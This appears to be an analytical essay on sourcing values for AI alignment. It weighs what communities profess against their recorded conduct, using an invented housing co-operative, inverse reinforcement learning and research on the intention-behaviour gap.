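# Comparing professed values with lived behaviour: community deliberation as a source of values for AI

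## The idea of checking a community's values against its conduct

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human values. Researchers can look for those values in what people say matters to them in a survey, interview, vote or discussion (their professed values), or in what people do in ordinary life, as diaries, logs or an observer record it (their lived behaviour). The two often disagree, and this disagreement is usually called a value–action gap. For example, someone who holds that medical matters are private may still tell many people in their building about a neighbour's operation. An AI system that learns only from professed values gets too flattering a picture of the people it learns from, while one that learns only from behaviour also picks up their haste, habits and gossip.

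One proposed remedy leaves the checking to the community. Its members record their own conduct, compare it with the values they profess, and talk the differences through in community deliberation, a structured discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds before they reach a result. That result then guides how the AI system behaves. Parts of this idea appeared in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), which predicted systems that would assess online discussions to learn a community's priorities. Active exchanges with members would yield stated preferences, and passive ones would yield revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices. The roadmap also raised the hard case of a community that sets out to spread health misinformation. Comparing values with conduct would not solve this problem, since the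 members may live exactly as they profess.

### Why an AI developer has to choose a source

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that skill at prediction does not make the model safe or good at any particular task. The developer therefore trains it further to favour some answers over others, which requires a standard for what counts as better. If nobody sets one, habits learned from the training text will determine, for example, whether the model forwards a neighbour's medical news when asked. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats the choice of standard as the normative half of the alignment problem, which concerns which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode, as distinct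 from how to encode them.

Value specification means stating what an AI system should aim at or respect in a form that can guide its training or use. This is difficult. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) lists some of the statements that Collective Constitutional AI, a public-input project, had gathered as shared "values". They included a taste (the AI should be fun), a rule (it should not give advice) and a platitude (it should always do the right thing). A developer would need a good deal of guesswork to train a model on any of them.

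The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to build a reward function, which scores responses, and then adjusts the model so that its responses score higher. The model is therefore trained on the raters' values. Ouyang and colleagues, who applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, acknowledged this in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote. They said they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

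A written constitution sets out the values and behaviour a developer wants from a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) does this for Claude, Anthropic's model, and generally favours judgement, guided by explanations, over fixed rules. Anthropic says it uses the document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce practice conversations, sample responses and rankings of responses, which can then train later versions. The company also reports that it sought feedback from outside experts and input from earlier Claude models. Other developers, including OpenAI, publish comparable documents (Techzine, *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude*).

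How well an AI serves people can depend on whether it learns their values from what they say or from what they do. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI either in a written prompt or by making choices. Two choices had as much predictive value as a prompt. Participants were poor judges of which method was more accurate, and often picked the wrong one. This supports relying on conduct, but only weakly, because choosing between options in an experiment is very different from two weeks of somebody's life.

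Some researchers would rather not extract values at all. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that AI systems should learn to follow the living, changing norms of human societies, and that static documents such as constitutions are inadequate. Her objection also applies to the community exercise if it ends in a document that nobody revisits.

### How alignment research treats values

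Smart and colleagues studied what theory of human values the alignment literature uses. They started from four heavily cited papers and collected 576 others, published between 2016 and 2024, that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, excluded papers that used the term "value alignment" only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it, such as whether it defines values, whether it specifies whose values it means, and whether it treats values as fixed.

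The annotators found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Most (82%) used preferences in place of values, and only 9% started from principles. About 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. The annotators also looked for what anthropologists call thick description, an account of a value within the life of the people who act on it, and found it in 3%.

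The reasoning in the 82% of papers resembles the case for studying conduct. Economists who work with revealed preference hold that an observer can infer what people want from how they behave, and Smart and colleagues argue that alignment researchers adopted this assumption largely without considering alternatives. But the behaviour these researchers study is mostly a rater choosing between two machine-written answers, and in a growing number of papers the rater is another language model. Hardly anyone in this literature has studied how people behave outside such rating tasks.

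The percentages are less reliable than their precision suggests. Three of the four starting papers have learning from human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so a sample of papers that cite them was likely to focus on preferences. The annotators also disagreed fairly often. The review gives average agreement as around 85%, but the fifteen rows of its own table average about 70%. On whether a paper defines values, pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa runs low when nearly all answers fall on one side, as they do here, so the low value does not by itself discredit the result. Agreement on preferences versus principles was better, at 86% and a kappa of 0.47. On whether a paper treats values as static, the annotators agreed only 51% of the time, so the reported finding that 53%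 of papers do so is very unreliable.

The broad result probably still holds: the most cited work up to 2024 mostly used preferences and seldom addressed what values are or whose they are. Other researchers already rely on this result. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) repeats the 79% and 82% figures, and adds that a model's agreement with a whole population does not show whether a given user finds their own values reflected in the model.

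### The exercise in six steps

The community exercise tries to fill both holes, by naming the people concerned and by looking at their lives. It runs as follows.

1. The members of a group state what they value.
2. They record their own conduct for a set period, in the part of life that the AI system will touch.
3. The members or a researcher compare the record with the statements and mark where the two part ways.
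4. Each person explains their own mismatches.
5. The group deliberates on what the mismatches mean and what it wants to hold to.
6. The group, with the developer, turns the result into a value specification.

Steps 4 and 5 matter most. A comparison can reveal a mismatch between stated values and conduct, but not which of the two is in error. The person may have lapsed, or the statement may have been too broad and the conduct may follow another value that nobody thought to mention.

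Suppose the thirty members of a housing co-operative share an AI assistant that helps them write and pass on messages. Later sections return to this invented example. The members must decide how the assistant should handle messages about neighbours, such as a request to tell everyone on the staircase that the man on the second floor is home from hospital. When they state their values, twenty-seven members agree that "neighbours' personal matters are private". They then keep diaries for two weeks and log 60 messages about other people. In 24 of these (40%), the writer passed on details of someone's health or money without permission.

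A developer with only the vote would build an assistant that declines to send the hospital message, while one with only the diaries might well build an assistant that sends it, since members often send such messages. Neither developer knows whether the 24 messages were gossip or offers to do the shopping, or whether the people mentioned in them would have minded.

### Which steps researchers have already tried

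Several projects have paired stated values with a diary. For *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), eight people gave interviews before and after two weeks of diary-keeping, with at least five entries a week, about what makes prayer satisfying and how they go about it. To guide the design of AI for prayer, the researchers read the diaries for values and ways of living up to them, rather than for contradictions. Participants in *Constructing Everyday Well-Being* (2026) each picked a value keyword, devised small "missions" in its spirit, and carried them out over ten days while noting their thoughts. They then met in their peer groups for an hour's conversation. The procedure resembles the co-operative's exercise, but participants were deliberately trying to enact their chosen values, so their notes record good intentions and cannot show how often they forget those values on an ordinary day.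 The group conversations also did not lead to a specification for an AI system.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) provides a precedent for the comparison in step 3. It compared how much participants said each feature of a decision mattered to them with the estimated weight of each feature in their actual responses. The gap was largest among the people whose responses were most stable over time. They relied on very few features but reported that more of them mattered. A large gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone is erratic, which is a reason for caution before accusing anyone in the co-operative of hypocrisy.

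*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) went further, working with individuals. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month and filled in a 57-item questionnaire that scores a person on 19 values. The researchers then had an AI predict each person's answers from the chats. Its predictions matched the self-reports moderately well, but it tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. In two-hour interviews, participants reviewed the AI's interpretations, and some objected that it had given too much weight to what they happened to mention or had missed a cultural nuance. The study thus includes stating values, comparing them with a record and explaining the results, one person at a time. But the record consists of what people told a chatbot about their days, which is still a kind of statement. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design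 for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also works with individuals. A language model leads each user through a reflective dialogue, on the theory that people form many of their preferences only while thinking them over.

The closest match to the whole exercise is a set of workshops that Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, held with twelve academic researchers who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks beforehand, the participants kept diaries of what they had asked the model for, where its response went wrong, what they did about it and the outcome. In four workshops of about three hours each, every participant presented two diary entries and used what had happened to identify the value at stake. The groups sorted the cases into clusters, chose one kind of failure to tackle and rewrote it as a shared goal. One group of social scientists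 and humanities scholars wanted a model that would help them work carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people. Another group found that two of its values, reliability and sustainability, conflicted.

The study includes diaries, values, group negotiation and a shared goal for an AI system. However, the diaries record the model's lapses. In the co-operative, such diaries would list the assistant's blunders and omit the 24 messages that members themselves sent. The workshops also produced only goals and interface sketches, which nobody used to train a model. The participants came from the organisers' academic networks and were grouped by similar discipline, so they may have agreed more easily than thirty people who share a staircase would.

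Step 6 has had a larger trial, though without any record of conduct. In one pilot from the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, about a thousand Americans co-wrote a constitution, and the organisation and Anthropic trained a model on it. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose marking each provision of such a document as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement stays visible. That would suit a group whose members still disagree after deliberating. Their evidence so far comes from a computer simulation of citizens.

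A short search of preprints and the open web in late 2026 found no project that had taken one community through all six steps, though it could easily have missed a small or unpublished one. Yun and colleagues' participants discussed their own values privately with a researcher, and Arzberger and colleagues' participants brought a machine's mistakes to the group. No one in either study had to explain to their neighbours why they had done what they said they would not do, and this awkward part seems to be what is missing.

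## What statements and conduct each show about a person's values

Before the members of the housing co-operative can discuss a mismatch between their values and their conduct, they have to know what would count as one. Twenty-seven of them agreed that "neighbours' personal matters are private". Their agreement could express a value, but it could equally reflect a house rule they have grown used to, or a wish not to be talked about themselves.

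### What counts as a value

A preference ranks options, such as a text over a phone call. It depends on which options the person knows about, so it may change when a new one turns up. A goal is something a person is trying to bring about, such as getting a neighbour's shopping done by Friday. A norm is an expectation that members of a group hold each other to, and people may follow it only to avoid dirty looks. A value explains why someone has a preference or goal, or why they would defend a norm if others wanted to drop it.

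*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone looking for a restaurant in which to catch up with a close friend will check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation. Both are criteria, but only intimacy matters to the person beyond the choice of restaurant. Taylor thinks of such criteria as a language people use to judge their options, for example as noble or drab. In the co-operative, "Will everyone see this before lunch?" is an instrumental question about a message, while "Would he want them to know?" probably expresses a value. The distinction is not always clear, since a member may ask the second question only because offended neighbours make trouble at meetings.

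The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as broad goals that guide a person's life, apply across many situations and differ in importance. Nearly everyone endorses both kindness and security when asked about them separately, and people differ mainly in which they put first. The 57-item questionnaire that Yun and colleagues gave their chatbot users belongs to this tradition. On Schwartz's account, two members of the co-operative could sincerely endorse both privacy and helpfulness and still send different messages about the man home from hospital. An observer can learn how each member ranks the two values only from situations where they conflict.

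For Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher, valuing something involves more than believing that it is good. A person who values a thing also has feelings about it that seem warranted, such as distress at its loss, and treats considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do. Someone can therefore believe that chess is worthwhile without valuing it. This account is useful for reading the co-operative's diaries because it allows that a person can value something and still act against it for a stronger reason. The member who told the whole staircase may have thought about the man's privacy and decided that he needed visitors more. If his privacy never crossed her mind, that would count more heavily against her professed value. Neither the vote nor a list of sent messages can show which happened.

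### What only a statement can convey

Two members may send the same message about an operation, one to find someone who can do the shopping and the other because it makes a good story, and only they can explain why they sent it. People can also describe ideals they have not yet managed to live up to. A member who keeps forgetting to ask permission may still want an assistant that reminds her to ask, and nobody could infer that wish from her messages.

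Conduct also shows little about options that people never had. If the building has a single group chat, a member who would rather tell only the two neighbours with a car has never had the chance to do so. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds the economist Amartya Sen's worry that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. An observer who relies on their choices may then think they are content when they are only resigned.

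The diaries also don't record restraint. They list the 60 messages that members sent, but not the ones they considered and decided not to send. Members passed on a private detail in 24 of the 60 messages, or 40%. If they had held one back on 40 other occasions, the rate would be 24 in 100, or 24%. Only the members could say how often they held back.

### How statements mislead

The best-known problem is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. It is hard to raise a hand against privacy in a meeting of neighbours. A secret ballot removes some of this pressure, but people still want to think well of themselves. One would expect a vote of twenty-seven out of thirty from a discreet community, but also from an indiscreet one in which disagreeing looks bad. Agreeing is also easy because the statement doesn't mention anything that members would have to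 give up.

Vagueness is at least as serious a problem. People who all say they value honesty may pay attention to different things. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* distinguishes three values called honesty. One person matches their confidence in a claim to the evidence for it, another chooses words that the listener will not misread, and a third tries to speak in a way that feels true to themselves. An AI system built to help one of them could easily irritate the other two.

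What people ask of AI systems is good evidence of this problem. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examined 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey that asked English-speaking online workers to write two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. A researcher coded the answers for the values they mentioned, using a list based on Schwartz's theory. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, more than twice as often as any other value, and nobody asked for the opposite.

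Most of these people simply used a word such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more wanted different things. Some wanted the model to lay out the facts from all sides so that they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reputable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group referred to science or to processes such as peer review. A few asked for knowledge even when it is unpopular, or told the model to reject political correctness. These instructions conflict when a user asks about a disputed medical claim, because reporting the expert consensus would satisfy one person and look like censorship to another. A developer who saw only the 49% would miss this disagreement.

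Omissions are just as easy to misread. Only 41 of the 1,500 participants mentioned privacy, 30 of them to ask for it, and nobody asked for anything to do with self-respect or meaning in life. This doesn't show that they don't care about these things. The question was about an AI model, not their own lives, the answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the survey of about twenty questions in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers as "top of mind" and suggest that people leave out what they take for granted. The co-operative's list of values will have similar gaps, because few people think to write down that neighbours shouldn't steal each other's post.

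The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers and agreed only moderately with the main coder (a kappa of 0.49). The main coder had also seen how an AI model coded the same material before she coded the full set. The finding about different meanings depends less on the coding, because the participants' own words show it.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked a random sample of 50 conversations that PRISM participants had held with AI models. Twelve of the responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two conversations, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Users often could not tell which answer was wrong. One participant who knew a lot about Italian comics pressed the model until it made something up, whereas another dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. Someone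 who picks a false answer believing it is true may care about truth as much as anybody, so these choices do not necessarily show a gap between values and actions. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often people pick the least accurate answer, but they show that an observer cannot infer a person's values from a choice without knowing what that person believed.

### Reading values off choices

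Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference that goes back to Paul Samuelson. The method assumes that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that this assumption is often good enough, but they add that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that a person wanted to fail.

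The machine-learning version is inverse reinforcement learning. Instead of adjusting behaviour to score well on a given reward function, the program starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make sense of it. Many versions assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and make mistakes more often when the options are close. For a choice between sharing a private detail and withholding it, the usual formula is

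P(share) = e^(b × R(share)) / (e^(b × R(share)) + e^(b × R(withhold)))

Here R is the reward that the person attaches to each option, and b measures how reliably their choices follow those rewards. At b = 0 they choose either option with equal probability, and when b is large they almost always pick the one they value more.

The formula puts privacy, kindness and convenience on a single numerical scale. Smart and colleagues point out that this assumes monism, a philosophical position, and that pluralists deny that values reduce to one dimension. The more serious difficulty, which remains even if monism is correct, is that the same behaviour can fit several accounts of a person. Suppose one member of the co-operative writes ten messages about neighbours and passes on a private detail in eight of them. The odds of sharing are then 4 to 1, which the formula yields whenever b times the difference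 between the two rewards is about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. At least four accounts of her are consistent with this record.

| Account of the member | Reward for sharing | Reward for withholding | How she chooses | Predicted sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes sharing and is fairly consistent | 1 | 0 | b = 1.39 | 80% |
| She likes sharing half as much and is twice as consistent | 0.5 | 0 | b = 2.77 | 80% |
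| She values privacy and tends to choose against it | 0 | 1 | b = −1.39 | 80% |
| She has no preference and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Shares eight times in ten regardless | 80% |

If she is equally consistent in everything she does, the two accounts in which she likes sharing differ only in the units of the scale. But if she is more careless with messages than with money, an analyst who assumes equal consistency will misjudge how much sharing matters to her compared with other things. If the account in which she values privacy is right, an assistant would need to do the opposite of what she does. More data of the same kind would not show which account is right, because 800 disclosures in 1,000 messages would fit all four equally well.

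Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some "planner" connects the two. A planner is their term for whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations would not identify the person's reward function.

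Their main result is that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, which sets a minimum length. Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum, such as that the person wants nothing and simply acts this way, or that they want exactly whatever they do. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person has the opposite values but acts against them, adds only a few symbols to the program. A sensible explanation needs more than the minimum because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong these are in each setting. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people are willing to pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for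 wine, and a full explanation would have to include such details. They argue that sensible explanations are long but do not prove it. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

Nobody in the co-operative will seriously suggest that the member consistently picks what she values less, but ruling that out relies on a belief about how people work that did not come from her messages. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They note that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. The explanation based on habit is a much bigger practical problem because it is entirely believable. Asking the member would help, but her answer would not be decisive, because people's accounts of their own values can shift with something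 as trivial as the order of the questions.

### Choices made on impulse

Online platforms hold some of the largest records of conduct, and their operators routinely infer what users want from what they click on and how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these operators to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host would almost certainly have been right to refill it.

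Kleinberg and colleagues model a user scrolling through posts or videos as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. They judge the benefit of a visit by the reflective self's standards. That self gains something from each item until it has had enough, and after that it only loses time.

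An example with invented numbers illustrates the basic model. Suppose a user wants five items per visit on average, each worth 3 units, and viewing an item takes 1 unit of time, which is subtracted from the benefit. After having had enough, the user keeps viewing items for as long as they appeal to impulse. If half of all items do, the user views one extra item on average, for a total of six and a net benefit of 15 − 6 = 9. If 90% do, the user views nine extra items on average, so the visit more than doubles in length and the net benefit falls to 15 − 14 = 1. At 92%, the average visit does more harm than good, and a user who foresees this will stop visiting. An operator who tracked only the length of visits would have seen steady improvement until then.

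Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading conduct and does not require greed. They also stress that longer visits can be a good sign, since people stay longer when the content gets better. The work is theoretical and does not measure how much real viewing is impulsive. It also treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's actual preferences, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. One could object that an evening of silly videos is sometimes what a person wants, and that their later regret is less sincere. The co-operative faces the same question about its 24 messages and cannot answer it by counting them.

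### Recording what people do

So far the record of conduct has been taken as accurate. Real records are not, and their errors depend on how people make them.

Diaries let people record events soon after they happen and add context, such as why they sent a message. But people record only what they notice and are willing to admit. A member who does not think of an operation as private will not log a message about it as a disclosure. If members left out one in three of the messages that disclosed something, the true figure would be 36 out of 72, or 50%, rather than the 40% recorded in the diaries. Keeping a diary may also change how people behave, since having to write down each lapse gives them a reason to avoid it.

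Experience sampling relies even less on memory. People receive phone prompts at random moments and report what they are doing or feeling right then. This works well for moods and for activities that fill much of the day, but badly for brief, rare acts. The co-operative's members sent an average of two messages each in a fortnight. If a message takes five minutes to write and each member answers six prompts a day, a prompt would arrive during the writing of about two of the 60 messages.

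Device logs record exact times and durations without relying on memory, but they have other weaknesses, which *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use* describes for smartphones. A screen-time log shows how many minutes someone spent in an app, but little about what they did there, such as whether they were scrolling or talking to a friend. When researchers ask participants to find and upload their own logs, only 13% to 35% comply, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A log of the co-operative's messages would contain all 60 in full. It would not show that the man on the second floor had said on the stairs that everybody could know, and it would include the words of people who never agreed to take part.

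An observer in the building could notice tone, setting and who was in earshot. But people tend to behave differently when somebody is watching, and no observer can follow thirty people for two weeks.

Research on phones and social media suggests that people would answer inaccurately if asked at the end of the fortnight how often they had passed on something private. This evidence is unusually good because researchers can compare people's reports of their use with logs. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 106 estimates of how closely the two agree and found only a moderate correlation. Self-reports rarely matched the logs, and questionnaires about problematic media use were even more weakly related to logged use. Parry and colleagues describe a self-report of behaviour as an index of what people believe they do. If so, a remembered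 total counts at least partly as a statement rather than as conduct.

Self-reports of smartphone use contain large errors. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a recent meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of self-reports came within 5% of the logged time (six minutes for someone who logged two hours). *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students*, drawing on a systematic review, says that under-reporting and over-reporting were about equally common across studies, and that people who were lonelier, more depressed or less satisfied with their lives tended to be less accurate. Researchers therefore cannot correct self-reports by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

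A wish to look good does not explain every error in how people report their own behaviour. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported an average of 146 minutes a day on four platforms, but their logged average was 102. Women overestimated by 58 minutes and men by 22. Few people boast about time on social media, so memory and guesswork probably explain more of the overestimate than self-flattery does.

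Estimates are more accurate when they cover a recent, well-defined period. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared self-reports from 495 adolescents with a tracking app, which recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents reported an average of 1.44 hours when asked about the past year, but 1.63 when asked just after the tracking period. Because these are averages, large overestimates and underestimates by individuals could have cancelled out. The adolescents may also have paid more attention to their use because they knew it was being tracked. It would be sensible for the co-operative to have members make their entries on the day and, with their agreement, check a sample against the messages they sent.

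### Stating against showing in one experiment

Both sources are faulty, so it would be useful to know which one an AI can learn more from about a person. Ellis and Huang, whose experiment the previous section mentioned, tested this directly using choices between lotteries. They recruited US adults online. Of the 296 who finished, they excluded six who gave the AI useless instructions and 23 who appeared to have pasted text into theirs, which left 267.

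Each subject chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote a prompt of any length telling an AI how to choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. For each subject, Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one AI agent and the prompt to another, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The subject then made 13 more choices from similar pairs, without knowing that these would be used to test the agents. The agents' decisions could determine a bonus payment, so subjects had reason to choose and write carefully.

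The agent with the choices predicted 74% of the later choices correctly, and the agent with the prompt predicted 71%. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at about 9.6 correct predictions out of 13 compared with 9.2. An agent that knew nothing about the subject scored 65%, or about 8.5 out of 13, so neither kind of information improved the predictions much. Both agents' averages were also raised by two pairs in which one lottery was clearly better, where they were right at least 95% of the time. On the remaining pairs, they scored between 66% and 70%.

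Two choices were enough to match the written prompt only if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose a well-known inconsistency. With two easy choices, the agent reached only 68%. In one set designed to expose the inconsistency, a person first chooses between a sure prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, and then between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. The second pair divides both chances by four, yet people often take the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. For subjects who showed no such inconsistencies, the choices had no significant advantage over the prompt. With each additional inconsistency, the agent given the prompt lost 4.1 percentage points and the agent given the choices lost 2.6.

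A written description can apparently guide an agent about as well as a person's choices can. Ellis and Huang gave the same model each subject's 13 choices and had it write the description that the subject might have written. An agent given only this description scored 73%, close to the score of one given the choices themselves. The AI's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. People apparently left out a lot that they could have said, which is an argument for interviewing them rather than just giving them a blank text box. The main findings held when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, although descriptions written by that model did no better than the subjects' own.

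The averages also hide differences between people. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, the prompt worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When subjects chose which agent would act for them, 82% chose one they expected to do at least as well as the other. Excluding ties, only 56% chose the better agent, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.133). With fewer than 200 people in this comparison, a true figure of 60% would also fit the data, so people may have some insight into which agent is better. Still, the result suggests that the co-operative shouldn't simply let each member decide whether their words or their diary describes them better.

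When an agent had both kinds of information and they pointed to different choices, Claude followed the written prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang think the difference may reflect how the two companies train their models. If a community gave an assistant both its statements and its records without saying which to follow when they conflict, that important decision would depend on which supplier the community chose.

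The experiment is limited in what it can show about values because Ellis and Huang scored both agents on how well they predicted later choices. A prompt therefore counted as wrong whenever the subject failed to follow it, even though someone who writes "never gamble for the big prize" and then gambles for it may have described an aspiration accurately. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when self-control or social desirability makes their words and choices differ.

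The other limitation is that lotteries have very little moral content. Only the person choosing gains or loses, and nobody will ask for an explanation afterwards. By Taylor's definition, a taste for safe bets is hardly a value. Most people who take the safer lottery are not trying to uphold or honour anything, and they would not feel ashamed of having taken the other. The experimenters also decided in advance what mattered about each option, and displayed it as prizes, probabilities and five summary statistics. In the co-operative, much of the disagreement is about what matters in the first place. One member sees the hospital message as a request for help and another sees it as gossip, and until they have talked about it, there is no agreed description of the choice to be predicted.

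## Why words and conduct differ, and which should count

The co-operative's members voted for privacy and then passed on private details in 24 of 60 messages. Psychologists and sociologists have studied such gaps since the 1930s, and their work gives several reasons to think the members may have meant their vote. People often fail to act on values they sincerely hold, and some people behave better than they said they would.

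### What studies of people have found

The sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time when prejudice against Asians was widespread there. They made 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds and were refused only once. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to these businesses asking whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said they would not. *Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) reports that only one said yes. An AI receptionist trained on those replies would have turned away the couple, even though the staff had served them.

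LaPiere's 1934 study has obvious flaws. His presence may have swayed the staff, although a column for the Association for Psychological Science plays this down. He saw the couple's initial reception in 84% of cases, and the pattern was much the same when he was absent. The survey is a bigger problem. Nearly half of the businesses never answered, and whoever opened the letter may not have been the person at the desk. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, and it is much easier to refuse them by post than to turn away two particular people in person.

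Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have commonly misinterpreted LaPiere's study. They define a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so on their reading LaPiere found a gap between people's attitudes and their answers to a questionnaire. This may be a fair account of what happened, but it decides by definition which source counts, because no statement could be a better guide to a tendency to act than conduct is.

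Later researchers have mostly studied intentions, which are closer to action than values are. Someone who values their health may or may not intend to go running on Tuesday. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies. Psychologists regard this as large, though it means intentions account for only about 28% of the variation in what people do.

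A correlation also doesn't show that people would behave differently if their intentions changed. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore collected 47 experimental tests in which one group received a treatment that strengthened its intentions and another did not. A medium-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, of about a third of a standard deviation. Sheeran and Webb estimate that people carry out their intentions roughly half the time.

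When people's behaviour differs from their intentions, it is usually because they did not do something they meant to do. Prestwich et al. (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, cite a review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47% of the people who intended to act did not, whereas only 7% of those who intended not to act did so anyway. The 7% figure is a poor guide to how often people in the co-operative will gossip about a neighbour after intending not to, because people often gossip on impulse but rarely go for cancer screening that way.

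According to Sheeran and Webb, people are more likely to act on an intention based on their own beliefs than on one based on social pressure, and the best predictor of action is the intention's stability over time. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (2022) likewise links strong intentions to both stability and better prediction of behaviour. Sheeran and Webb also describe research in which people were less likely to carry out an intention that mattered to their identity once others had noticed it, apparently because they already felt like the kind of person they wanted to be. In a show of hands for privacy, members may raise their hands because their neighbours are watching, and being seen to do so may make them feel discreet already and less likely to follow through.

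Studies of moral conduct outside the laboratory are rarer. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days, asking whether they had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Of the 13,240 responses, 28.9% described such an act. Religious participants reported doing good and bad deeds about as often as non-religious ones. A separate group of 249 judges read descriptions of the deeds and rated those of religious and non-religious participants as equally right or wrong.

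The two groups did differ in how they felt about their deeds. Religious participants reported more guilt and embarrassment about the bad ones and more pride in the good ones. If, as Scheffler holds, valuing something includes having feelings about it, this is evidence of a difference in values that a count of deeds would miss. Hofmann and colleagues also found signs of moral licensing, in which a good deed seems to give people permission for a bad one. Participants who had reported doing something good were more likely than average to report doing something bad later the same day. If this holds in the co-operative, a member who fetches a neighbour's prescription in the morning may be a little more likely to gossip in the evening.

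These results depend entirely on what participants noticed and chose to report. Participants were more than twice as likely to hear about immoral acts as about moral ones, and more likely to report doing good than doing harm. Jesse Graham, a psychologist quoted in Pacific Standard, thought the study suggested that moral life consists largely of noting one's own good deeds and gossiping about other people's bad ones. Hofmann and colleagues also compared groups by religion and politics and did not check individuals against the values they professed, so their study does not measure how often people fall short of their own standards.

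### Whether talk is evidence

The sociologists Jerolmack and Khan think their colleagues trust what people say far too much. They use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the error of inferring from such statements how people act in real situations. One of their examples is Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian's study of hiring. By Jerolmack and Khan's account, a survey of employers suggested a callback rate of 61.7% for a black applicant with a criminal record, but when such applicants actually applied, employers called back 14.7%.

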